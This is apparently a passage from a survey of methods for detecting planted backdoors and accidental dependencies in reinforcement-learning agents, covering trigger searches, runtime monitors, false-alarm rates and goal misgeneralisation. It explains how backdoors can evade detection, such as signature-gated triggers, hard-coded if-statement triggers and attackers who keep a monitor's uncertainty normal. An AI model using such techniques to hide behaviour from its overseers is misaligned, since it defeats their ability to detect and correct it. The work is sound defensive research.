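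- In the observing phase, the opponent does nothing for 50 steps while the method adds up the suspect's losses. If they exceed a threshold, the opponent receives the reward for winning, and otherwise the penalty for losing. In games between humanoids, the test is whether the suspect falls over.

The observing phase gives a triggered agent time to fail, since in preliminary experiments its behaviour became clearly different only after about 40 steps. The opponent does nothing during this phase, which should also help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary defeat. A skilful opponent can beat a clean agent by blocking its path, but an agent that collapses while its opponent is idle has some other weakness.

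Whether the backdoor activates can depend on the starting positions, so the method trains a separate opponent for each of many random seeds. The examiner then looks at the proportion of seeds that led to a trigger. In the published experiments, the method separated all the backdoored agents from the clean ones, across several games and types of agent.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which *PolicyCleanse* builds on, the trigger was an opponent standing still. The search's observing phase could activate such a backdoor by itself, whatever the opponent had learned to do beforehand. Finding that trigger would therefore be weak evidence that the search can find a more complicated sequence.

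### Using the agent's own value estimate

BIRD uses the distortion that can make HIGHLIGHTS unreliable as a clue. If the attacker rewarded the harmful action during training, the agent's value estimate will be too high whenever the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a change Δ to the observation that makes the value estimate as high as possible:

maximise over Δ: average of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) over the states s that the agent visits

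The search penalises changes that are large or scattered, because existing patch triggers are small and compact. It can also choose a different change Δ for each state, in case the trigger moves around the screen.

Chen and colleagues then add Δ to the agent's observations at every step and measure the real return. A clean agent has learned its value estimate from real rewards, so a change that raises the estimate should improve its play or have little effect. In a backdoored agent, the estimate rises but the real return collapses. The score is

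φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference in return

and BIRD reports a backdoor if φ is −0.9 or lower.

A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, so the agent's margin ranges from −21 to 21 and can change by at most 42. Suppose an agent normally wins by 20 points. If Δ makes it lose by 20, φ is −40/42 = −0.95, and BIRD reports a backdoor. If Δ makes it lose by 10, φ is −30/42 = −0.71, and BIRD does not report one, even though the agent now loses every game. Chen and colleagues chose a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They assume that the agent plays almost optimally without the trigger, and advise adjusting the threshold for weaker agents.

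BIRD reports nearly perfect detection at this threshold in tests across ten environments and three types of attack. The method also did better than judging an agent by the size of the recovered trigger, the usual test for image classifiers.

BIRD needs the agent's value estimate as well as a clean environment. A supplier could leave the value estimate out, because the agent does not need it to act. The recovered trigger may also differ from the real one. When Chen and colleagues retrained agents to ignore a recovered trigger, the agents often remained vulnerable to the original, so the researchers had to add a step that resets some of the network's neurons.

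### Planning the opponent's moves

Training an opponent by trial and error can get stuck on a mediocre tactic. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, instead plan the opponent's moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs also use to look ahead. The tree starts from one state of the game, and each branch is a possible move by the opponent. A simulator works out how the suspect agent responds and how much reward it loses. The search scores each move as

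score = immediate loss to the suspect + γ × score of the best move found after it

A damaging sequence therefore raises the scores of the moves that lead to it, and the search explores that part of the tree more thoroughly.

A simulated body has continuous actions, so the search cannot list every move. Suppose a joint can take any position from −1 to 1, and the search has tried −0.5, 0 and 0.6, which reduced the suspect agent's reward by 1, 2 and 8 points. For its next move, the search sometimes picks a position at random. Otherwise, it picks one closer to 0.6, the most damaging position so far, than to either of the other two, so between 0.3 and 1. Finally, it replays the best sequences to confirm that they reliably make the agent fail.

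Plan2Cleanse found a trigger more than 99% of the time in contests between humanoids. In a simulated mobile phone network with a stealthy backdoor, it improved the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. It needs a simulator, but not the agent's parameters or its value estimate. After deployment, the examiner can also replan the agent's action whenever an opponent's move is close to a known trigger, which raised the win rate in a humanoid contest from 35% to 53%.

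Chen, Chin and colleagues also tried to reproduce SHINE's results on Atari games, but could not match the published performance even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author. This is a reason to treat SHINE's high scores with some caution until another team reproduces them.

A sequence that makes an agent fail is not necessarily a planted trigger. Plan2Cleanse accepts any sequence that leads to a low return. As a control, the researchers ran the backdoored agent without a trigger to check that it does not fail spontaneously, but this does not measure how often the same search would find a way to defeat a clean agent. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass, for example, could be defeated even without a backdoor. If a normally trained agent is available, the examiner should replay the sequence against it too, since a planted trigger should do little harm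 to an agent without the backdoor.

### When the return gives no guidance

PolicyCleanse, BIRD and Plan2Cleanse all recognise a backdoor by a fall in the agent's return. By default, none of them would detect the delivery robot's detour. Plan2Cleanse lets the examiner define other bad outcomes, but an examiner would think to search for situations that send the robot past the door only if they already suspected the door.

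Searches that learn from the return also need some reward for getting close to the trigger. Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of ten moves and the opponent has six possible moves at each step, which makes about 60 million possible sequences. If nine correct moves have no effect, a guided search gets no sign that it is close and does no better than guessing. Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that tree search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating it with different random seeds.

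Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues found that their Colorful Memory agents often chose the wrong object when the walls only resembled the trigger pattern. That would make the trigger easier to find, because a search could start from a similar pattern and refine it. But they made these errors less frequent by including similar patterns in the clean training episodes. An attacker could do the same, so this kind of search may fail on a carefully made backdoor.

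### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored model changes its behaviour only when the input contains a valid signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so an examiner who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from the original model.

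Such a backdoor would defeat many explanation methods as well as trigger searches. Blurring regions, testing counterfactuals and fitting a surrogate all depend on the model's outputs, which would match the original's on every input the examiner could find. The derivatives on clean inputs would match too, because an examiner can estimate them from the model's outputs on slightly changed inputs. Someone who could read the network's weights might still find the part that checks the signature.

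The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as much of internet security does, and that the attacker can build a signature check into the model. Poisoning the training data, as in TrojAI, would be unlikely to produce such a check. The proof concerns classifiers, but a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions is a kind of classifier. The input must have room for a signature, which is typically several hundred bits long. A 7×7 view in which each square either contains lava or does not can carry only 49 bits, but a camera image has plenty of room.

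Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for examiners who *can* read all the weights, but it applies to a much narrower class of models, which combine many features that are normally chosen at random. The attacker instead chooses the features secretly, in a way that looks random, and the proof assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve. The TrojAI agents learned their features through training, so this result does not cover them or rule out the traces that the TrojAI detectors found.

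## Watching an agent in use

A backdoor that no search can find still changes the agent's behaviour when its trigger appears. A monitor that runs alongside the agent can check for this change using only a record of the agent's normal behaviour, without guessing what the trigger is.

Most monitors work in three steps.

1. Run the agent in a clean environment and record some quantity at every step.
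2. Summarise the normal values, for example by finding the level that only 5% of them exceed.
3. Calculate the same quantity while the agent is in use, and raise an alarm when it is abnormal.

Researchers have monitored agents in use through the activity inside the network, the agent's action probabilities, and the combination of state and action. The choice depends largely on access. Monitoring state and action requires only a record of what the agent observed and did, while the other two methods require access to the network's internals or its output probabilities.

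### Activity inside the network

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) starts from a defence, published by Bharti and colleagues in 2022, that cleans each observation before the agent receives it. The defence learns from clean frames which pixel patterns are normal, then removes anything in a new frame that doesn't fit them. In Breakout, it erased a 3×3 white square from the corner of the screen.

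Vyas and colleagues replaced the white square trigger with a missing brick in the wall. The defence left this new trigger in place, presumably because clean frames also contain gaps in the wall. The agent's score barely recovered, however many clean frames or patterns the defence used. Running the defence also took several days, longer than training the agent.

The researchers then looked for signs of a trigger inside the network, using a version of LavaWorld with an extra row of three lava squares. When the row lined up with the wall of lava, the two formed a cross, and the backdoored agent walked into it. Without the cross, the backdoored agent succeeded in about 95% of episodes, as did a clean agent.

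The researchers compared the activity of 256 neurons in 3,219 samples with the cross in view and 3,682 with the goal in view. Some neurons behaved quite differently in the two cases. This is weak evidence by itself, because a clean agent's neurons would probably also respond differently to lava and to a goal, and about 13 of the 256 would differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

Their classifier provides better evidence because it learns only from clean episodes. It finds a normal range for each of 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes, such as the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles, and flags an episode if too many activations fall outside these ranges. On an ordinary step, each neuron has about a 4% chance of being outside its range, so two or three of the 64 would be outside on average, and a step where a trigger pushed 15 outside would stand out.

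Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each, or 720 settings. The best setting caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. An examiner who has never seen the trigger can't choose a setting this way and should expect somewhat worse results. The classifier also judged whole episodes, so the test does not show whether an alarm would come before the agent reached the lava.

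### Action probabilities

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues monitor the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. They measure how far these are from normal with a drift score:

drift = ½ × Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose an agent has two actions with mean probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in clean runs, and both standard deviations are 0.1. Probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 are each half a standard deviation from their means, so the drift is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are each six standard deviations away, so the drift is ½ × (36 + 36) = 36.

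The score does not depend on what is on the screen. Suppose a Pong agent moves up with probability 0.9 in half of its clean steps and down with probability 0.9 in the other half. Each action's probability then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so every clean step has a drift of 1. If a trigger makes the agent move down when it should move up, the drift is still 1. The method therefore depends on backdoored policies having unusual probabilities, and would miss one that only chose a familiar action at the wrong time.

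Yu and colleagues found that backdoored agents' drift scores usually differ from those of clean agents, even when no trigger is present. The backdoored agents' scores were more widely spread in Atari games, but unusually concentrated in contests between simulated bodies. To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs. It flags the run if this combined score is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, so by design it also flags about 5% of clean runs.

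The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. In the contests, these two measures alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84. Adding a third measure, which tracks how abruptly the rarity of the drift scores changes from step to step, raised the AUROC to 0.96–0.98. With 1% of clean episodes wrongly flagged, the full method detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes, compared with 45% to 52% without the third measure.

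BehaviorGuard can also intervene during a run. If the drift exceeds the 95th percentile from clean runs for five steps in a row, it starts replacing the agent's actions, with a probability of 0.5 at each step. The replacement is the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. In Pong, this raised the triggered agent's average score from 2.1 to 18.2, slightly above its 16.9 without triggers. But the replacement ignores the current state, so in a car, the most common action at step 130 could be wrong for the traffic ahead.

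The monitor doesn't use rewards, which helps against attackers who keep the rewards looking normal. On a scale where 1 means a full return to clean performance, it scored 1.09 against such an attack, compared with 0.72 for SHINE and 0.64 for BIRD. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift low.

### Uncertainty about state and action together

*PolicyGuard* scores states and actions together because an action can be normal in one state and strange in another. It fits EDGE's model to 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment, but uses the model's uncertainty instead of its step weights.

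A Gaussian process is more certain about inputs that resemble its data. In the simplest case, with one reference point at a distance d from the new input, the uncertainty is

variance = 1 − exp(−d²)

if distances are in suitable units. At a distance of 0.5 the variance is 0.22, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.98. The real model measures distances between a recurrent network's summaries of the episode so far, and uses many reference points. A step with an unusual state, an unusual action or an unusual pairing of the two should be far from all of them.

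Part of EDGE's model compares whole episodes, but a monitor has to judge step 100 before step 101 has happened. *PolicyGuard* keeps the real steps 1 to 100 and adds an ending, steps 101 to 200, from a recorded reference episode. It repeats this with many recordings, calculates the variance at step 100 each time, and averages the middle half of the results. For example, if eight endings gave variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30, it would discard the two lowest and the two highest and get 0.04. Detection got worse with fewer than 64 endings.

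A borrowed ending may not fit the real beginning, since the ball could jump across the screen between steps 100 and 101. This has a limited effect because the network processes the episode in order. Its summary of step 100 depends only on the real steps, and the ending affects only the part that compares whole episodes.

PolicyGuard averaged an AUROC of 0.856 for patch triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for opponent-action triggers in four contests. STRIP, a defence adapted from image classifiers, scored higher on patches, at 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. PolicyGuard's weakest result was 0.766, in a race between simulated ants.

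The paper also proves that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average, but the proof assumes that the network's summaries of triggered steps are further from the reference points than those of clean steps, which is most of what an examiner would want to establish. The tests against informed attackers are more persuasive. In two contests, *PolicyGuard* gave the attacker access to the model, and the attacker chose harmful actions whose uncertainty matched that of normal play. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the usual rate, the agent did not learn the backdoor. Above 40% it did, but it played worse without the trigger, and its uncertainty with the trigger rose well above normal.

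The timing of the steps used in the main test may have made the task easier. The trigger had a 20% chance of appearing at each step, so it first appeared at about step 5 on average, and the test used only the first four steps after it appeared. If the clean steps came from throughout the game, a detector could have gained some of its score by telling early steps from late ones.

This sort of error can be large. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on faults in a simulated lunar lander. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when its scores after a fault were compared with those from earlier in the same episode, but 0.54 when they were compared with those from a clean episode at the same time step. The first figure was higher because the detector's scores drifted upwards as the episode went on.

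### Backdoors written as ordinary code

An attacker can hard-code a backdoor instead of training it into the network. An ordinary "if" statement checks for the trigger and switches control to a separate policy designed to lose. A company that can reach the agent only through a remote service cannot read the program, so it would never see the statement.

*PolicyGuard* tested several defences on hard-coded backdoors. The table gives the average AUROC.

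| Defence | Patch triggers | Opponent-action triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, adapted to query-only access | 0.500 | – |
| STRIP | 0.482 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.868 | 0.878 |

The paper attributes the failures to the lack of learned parameters for a search to exploit. That can't be the whole explanation, because PolicyCleanse does not read the agent's parameters. A more likely reason is that an "if" statement responds only to the exact trigger, so trying similar patterns doesn't help a search find it, though it often does with a trained backdoor.

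PolicyGuard and SHINE, which PolicyGuard ran here as a step-by-step detector, avoid this problem because they only have to detect that the agent has started to play differently, without finding the trigger. A separate losing policy may even make the change easier to detect, because it shares nothing with the normal policy.

### How many alarms are real

*PolicyGuard* was also tested against Q-Inception, a newer attack. In Pong, the monitor caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean ones. If half of all steps were triggered, as in the paper's main test set, 88% of alarms would be correct (0.753 / (0.753 + 0.101)).

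In use, triggers should be much rarer. If 1 step in 100 is triggered, 10,000 steps contain 100 triggered steps and 9,900 clean ones. The monitor raises about 75 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of steps that are triggered, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real when p is 0.01, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10.1% to about 0.8% with no loss of detection.

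The same calculation for the other two monitors gives better figures, but they judge whole episodes and the tests used different games and triggers.

| Monitor and test | Caught | False positives | Real alarms if 1 in 100 is triggered | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 is triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues, LavaWorld episodes | 92% | 3% | 24% | 3% |
| BehaviorGuard, You-Shall-Not-Pass episodes | 92% | 1% | 48% | 8% |
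| PolicyGuard, Pong steps | 75.3% | 10.1% | 7% | 0.7% |

A detector with a good AUROC can still have a very high false positive rate. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the best detector for a stuck engine control had an AUROC of 0.919, but to catch 95% of the faulty steps, it had to flag about 51% of the clean ones.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If PolicyGuard's errors were independent from one step to the next, three consecutive false alarms would occur only 0.1% of the time. The monitor would catch 43% of triggered three-step runs, and if 1 run in 100 were triggered, about 81% of triple alarms would be real. But neighbouring steps look alike, so a strange rally that causes one false alarm will probably cause several, and the true gain would be smaller.

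Averaging a detector's score over several steps also delays detection. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by the *OOD-RL-Bench* team, measured this delay for a detector of sensor and control faults. Averaging the score over 20 steps instead of using each step alone raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. The backdoored agents in *PolicyGuard* typically needed at least seven consecutive bad steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the contests, so a delay of six steps would leave little time to intervene.

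### What an alarm leaves unexplained

An alarm means that something is unlike the reference data, but it does not identify the cause. An unusually fast ball, a dusty camera, a new opponent and a trigger can all raise the same score. When *PolicyGuard* added random noise to the agent's observations, detection still worked well under mild noise but got much worse above a magnitude of 0.2.

Even a detector that reliably catches one kind of fault may be responding to a side effect. The best detector for the stuck engine control in *OOD-RL-Bench* used only the lander's state, with no information about the engines. It worked because the fault soon sent the lander to unusual places. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating this as a diagnosis of the fault. Similarly, a Pong monitor might raise an alarm several frames after the patch has disappeared, because the patch sent the paddle to an odd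 position.

An explanation has to identify the feature that changed the agent's action and hold up when the examiner tests it by removing that feature. A monitor's alarms reduce the number of frames the examiner has to explain, and the monitor can also supply the triggered frame that a saliency map needs. Even if only 7% of the alarms are real, the flagged frames are seven times as likely to contain the trigger as frames picked at random.

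### Using explanations to sort alarms

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at frame 104 of a Pong game. The examiner could investigate it in three stages.

1. **Find where it started.** Look back from the alarm to the frame where the score began to rise. BehaviorGuard waits for five abnormal steps, so the start is at least four frames earlier. Once the game is over, a step importance method can show which of these frames affected the result.
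2. **Find the feature.** Draw an attribution map for the agent's action in those frames, and compare it with maps of similar frames that raised no alarm.
3. **Test the feature.** Replay the game in a simulator without the feature, then add it to ordinary games, as with any suspected trigger.

The likely causes should give different results. With camera noise, the map would probably highlight scattered pixels, and removing any single region would not restore normal play. With an unusually fast ball, the map would highlight the ball, and the agent's action might be sensible. With a trigger patch, the same small region should recur across many alarms, and removing it should restore normal play.

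At ten decisions a second, a false positive rate of 10.1% produces about one false alarm per second, too many for anyone to investigate each by hand. The examiner would have to group alarms with similar maps and start with the groups that recur or precede a loss. This can work even if most alarms are false, as long as the false ones have varied causes. A frequent but harmless event, such as a new opponent's favourite serve, would also produce a large group of alarms, which only the third stage would rule out.

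Nobody appears to have tested this combination on agents with planted triggers. The closest test looked at ordinary faults in a humanoid robot. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that learns from simulation what each of the robot's sensor readings should be and how much each normally varies. It raises an alarm if one reading is far from its predicted value or if the readings as a whole are moderately far off. On the real robot, it detected 56 of 63 runs with a fault and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs.

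After an alarm, RAPT calculates how much each reading at each recent moment contributed to the abnormal score. A language model receives a summary of these attributions, the joint movements and sometimes a picture, and chooses the likely cause from 21 categories. With the picture, its first choice was right for 12 of 16 failures, and its top three choices included the right cause for all 16. The faults included collisions, unexpected loads and changes in the ground.

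This shows that an alarm followed by an explanation can help with real failures, but 16 is a small number, and Munn and colleagues chose cases that their monitor had already detected. They varied the picture rather than the attributions, so we can't tell how much the attributions helped. RAPT's attributions explain the *monitor's* score, so they can show that the left knee moved strangely, but not which input made the policy move it that way. To find a trigger, an examiner would need attributions for the policy itself.

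### Dependence on clean reference data

All three backdoor monitors need recordings of normal behaviour, and *PolicyGuard* acknowledges that a suitable clean environment may not exist. A mistake in these recordings can cause missed triggers or false alarms.

If the recordings contain the trigger, the monitor learns to treat it as normal. Vyas and colleagues' percentile limits can tolerate a few such steps. If fewer than 2% of the recorded steps contain a trigger that makes a neuron unusually active, the 98th percentile of that neuron's activity stays below the triggered level. A Gaussian process may be more vulnerable, because a few similar examples can greatly reduce its uncertainty. This is a practical concern with in-distribution triggers, which can appear in clean episodes. Randomized LavaWorld was estimated earlier to produce one lava cross per 1,800 layouts, so 20,000 clean episodes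 would contain about 11 crosses, each with a recording of the agent walking into the lava.

Recordings that cover too little of the agent's normal behaviour cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues expect that BehaviorGuard may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents or its policy is updated. A trigger could enter the reference data at each recalibration, so the examiner should keep the old recordings and check what has changed.

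Munn and colleagues' monitor can use either simulation or the real robot as its reference. When calibrated on simulation, it flags differences between the simulated robot and the real one, and during setup it exposed poorly tuned wrist motors. When calibrated on three one-minute runs of the real robot, it ignores such constant differences and mainly flags new events. The second option is more convenient in daily use, but any fault already present during those runs would become part of the reference.

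The recordings also determine what counts as a departure from normal behaviour. PolicyGuard's network learns to summarise episodes by predicting their final reward, so it could discard details that don't affect the reward. It might therefore miss the delivery robot's detour past a particular door, while BehaviorGuard could catch it if the robot's action probabilities became unusual. Neither would flag a constant habit. A Pong agent that relies on the score digits does so in every clean recording, so a monitor would treat this as normal and could raise an alarm only once the digits changed or disappeared.

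## Finding dependencies that nobody planted

Although a monitor cannot flag a constant habit, an accidental dependency is otherwise easier to find than a backdoor. It affects ordinary play, as the hint pixels did, so the examiner does not need to find a rare frame that contains a trigger. Nobody designed it to be hard to find or tampered with the value estimates or saliency maps to hide it. But the agent may play well and its explanations may look sensible until something in the environment changes.

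### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found an accidental dependency in Pong itself. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose each action in three readable stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the ball to a paddle. The third is a decision tree that uses these numbers to pick an action. This is a concept-based policy, which means it uses only quantities a person can name.

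The researchers traced one of the Pong agent's decisions through the tree and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue.

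To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to about the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary agents that learn from pixels and have no readable tree. Reading the SCoBots' tree had therefore helped uncover a weakness in the ordinary agents too. Saliency maps of the ordinary agents had not revealed it, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a competent player.

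An agent may play worse whenever something is missing from the screen, so hiding the paddle is not a conclusive test. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) ran a better test by editing the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. The average score of agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, fell from 16.0 to −12.6, compared with −20.1 for random play. Agents trained on the altered game from the start scored 18.1, so it was not harder to learn.

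An opponent that stands still is also the trigger Wang and colleagues planted in their simulated wrestlers and runners. An examiner who found the Pong weakness by searching through the opponent's moves could easily mistake it for a backdoor.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining them. The retrained agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. An ordinary network has no such list, so its developer would have to change the training instead.

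### What a readable copy can miss

The researchers converted small neural networks into the SCoBots' decision trees using VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. VIPER fits a surrogate policy in a loop.

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a decision tree to them.
2. Let the tree play, and record what the original policy would have done in each state the tree reaches. The tree's mistakes lead to states that the original rarely visits, so it needs examples of how to recover.
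3. Add these examples to the data. Then draw a new sample that favours states with a large gap between the original policy's best and worst action values.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample, repeat the process, and keep the tree that plays best.

In a SCoBot, the finished tree replaces the network, so anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy that acts. If the network stays in use and the tree only explains it, the tree has to match the network's behaviour closely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 17 works that fit a decision tree to an existing policy and 10 that learn one directly.

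The usual measure of fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action, is almost useless for finding a rare trigger. Suppose the examiner compares them in 100,000 states, 10 of which contain the trigger. If a tree that is right in all 10 agrees with the network 99.00% of the time, an otherwise identical tree that is wrong in all 10 would agree 98.99% of the time. The examiner would probably prefer the second tree if it were slightly shorter.

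VIPER's sampling step can help, but only if the agent's value estimates are sound. Like HIGHLIGHTS, it weights each state by the gap between the estimated values of the best and worst actions. If the gap is 8.0 in triggered states and 0.1 elsewhere, each triggered state is 80 times as likely to be sampled as any other, and the share of triggered states in the sample rises from 0.01% to about 0.8%. But a backdoor that distorts the value estimates can shrink the gap in triggered states, so that sampling gives them no extra weight.

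Fidelity can also mislead when the deciding input is common. Because the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, a tree that follows the paddle will closely match a network that follows the ball. Ordinary games cannot show which one the network uses. The examiner should also measure agreement in games where the ball and paddle are at different heights, such as those with a motionless opponent, and report it separately from the overall average.

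A tree is also limited to the features it receives. If its inputs are the positions of the ball and the paddles, it cannot contain a branch for a patch in the corner. A SCoBot with those inputs would not respond to the patch either, unless the patch caused errors in its object detector. But a pixel-based network receives the patch as part of its input, and a surrogate tree that uses only those positions would leave it out.

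Readable policies also have drawbacks. SCoBots scored about as well as pixel-based agents or better in nine Atari games, but experts had chosen their concepts and sometimes added rewards. The agents also read object positions from the console's memory, which a robot with a camera cannot do. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision tree directly, without first training a network for it to copy. In its case study, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. Reading the tree revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, and a corrected tree solved grids with random positions.

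### Simpler games that agents fail

Making a game easier is a useful way to look for accidental dependencies. If an agent does worse in a harder game, the difficulty may be to blame, but difficulty doesn't explain a lower score in a game that people find easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, *HackAtari* made all the cars the same colour. The PPO agents' average score fell from 31.4 to 24.6, while a few human players' average rose from 21.7 to 29.3.

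In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale. About 130 people each practised one of 15 Atari games, then played both the original and a simplified version. Their scores were higher on the simplified version in 13 of the games and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The pixel-based agents did much worse on most of the simplified versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

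The researchers chose changes they already knew caused trouble for most agents, so these figures do not show how often a random change would do so. In a wider set of changes across 17 games, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. They were insensitive to colour changes, but many rule changes still made them fail, so a readable policy can still depend on the wrong thing.

A large drop in score also doesn't show what caused it. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. When *HackAtari* removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the PPO agents' average score fell from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained on this safe version also scored 0. Agents in the original game tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because this earns more points than rescuing the joey, so the main fault is in the reward. Delfosse and colleagues corrected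 it by adding a reward for getting closer to the joey, and their SCoBots then completed the level.

### The coin at the end of the level

The Pong agents pursued the right goal using the wrong cue, but training can also produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

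Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a definition that closely resembles the definition of a backdoor. Let R be the intended reward and R′ a different one, such as a reward for reaching the right-hand end. An agent with policy π has misgeneralised if

π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R in the training levels, and

π ≈ π_R′ but not π_R in the new levels,

where π_R is a policy that maximises R. The difference from a backdoor is that nobody chose R′.

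How often an agent collects the coin is a poor test of whether the coin is its goal, because an agent that just moves right will often run into it. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions, and a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from avoiding monsters and obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

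Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate, using 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. A gradient saliency map of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

The agent's value estimate had come to depend on the wall, as these results suggest, but its policy had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. An examiner who explained only the value estimate would have found a real dependency but still mispredicted what the agent does.

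It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such preferences from the sequence of tasks on which an agent was trained. If this works for larger agents, an examiner who knows the training history could use the predictions to decide which changes to test first.

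### Editing a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed the network of a CoinRun agent that failed about 1 level in 200. The researchers grouped the activity in one of the network's middle layers into a few features, most of which responded to a recognisable object, such as a coin, an enemy or a buzzsaw. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate.

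This helped them explain individual failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far to the right in mid-air and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. The method also exposed brief errors of perception. The network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised the agent's estimated chance of success from 95% to 98% for one step.

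The examples of failures were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence that the features meant what they seemed to mean. The researchers therefore edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard at a time. If they had interpreted the features correctly, each edit should mainly increase collisions with that hazard. They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

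| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The edits had roughly the expected effects. Failures involving right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, which is not surprising because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence for the interpretation than a convincing picture, because the edits would probably have caused different collisions if the interpretation were wrong.

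The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, however. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit had only about 39% of that effect, and further editing could not raise this above about 50% without damaging other abilities. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Deleting a single feature that responds to a trigger could likewise leave the backdoor partly working.

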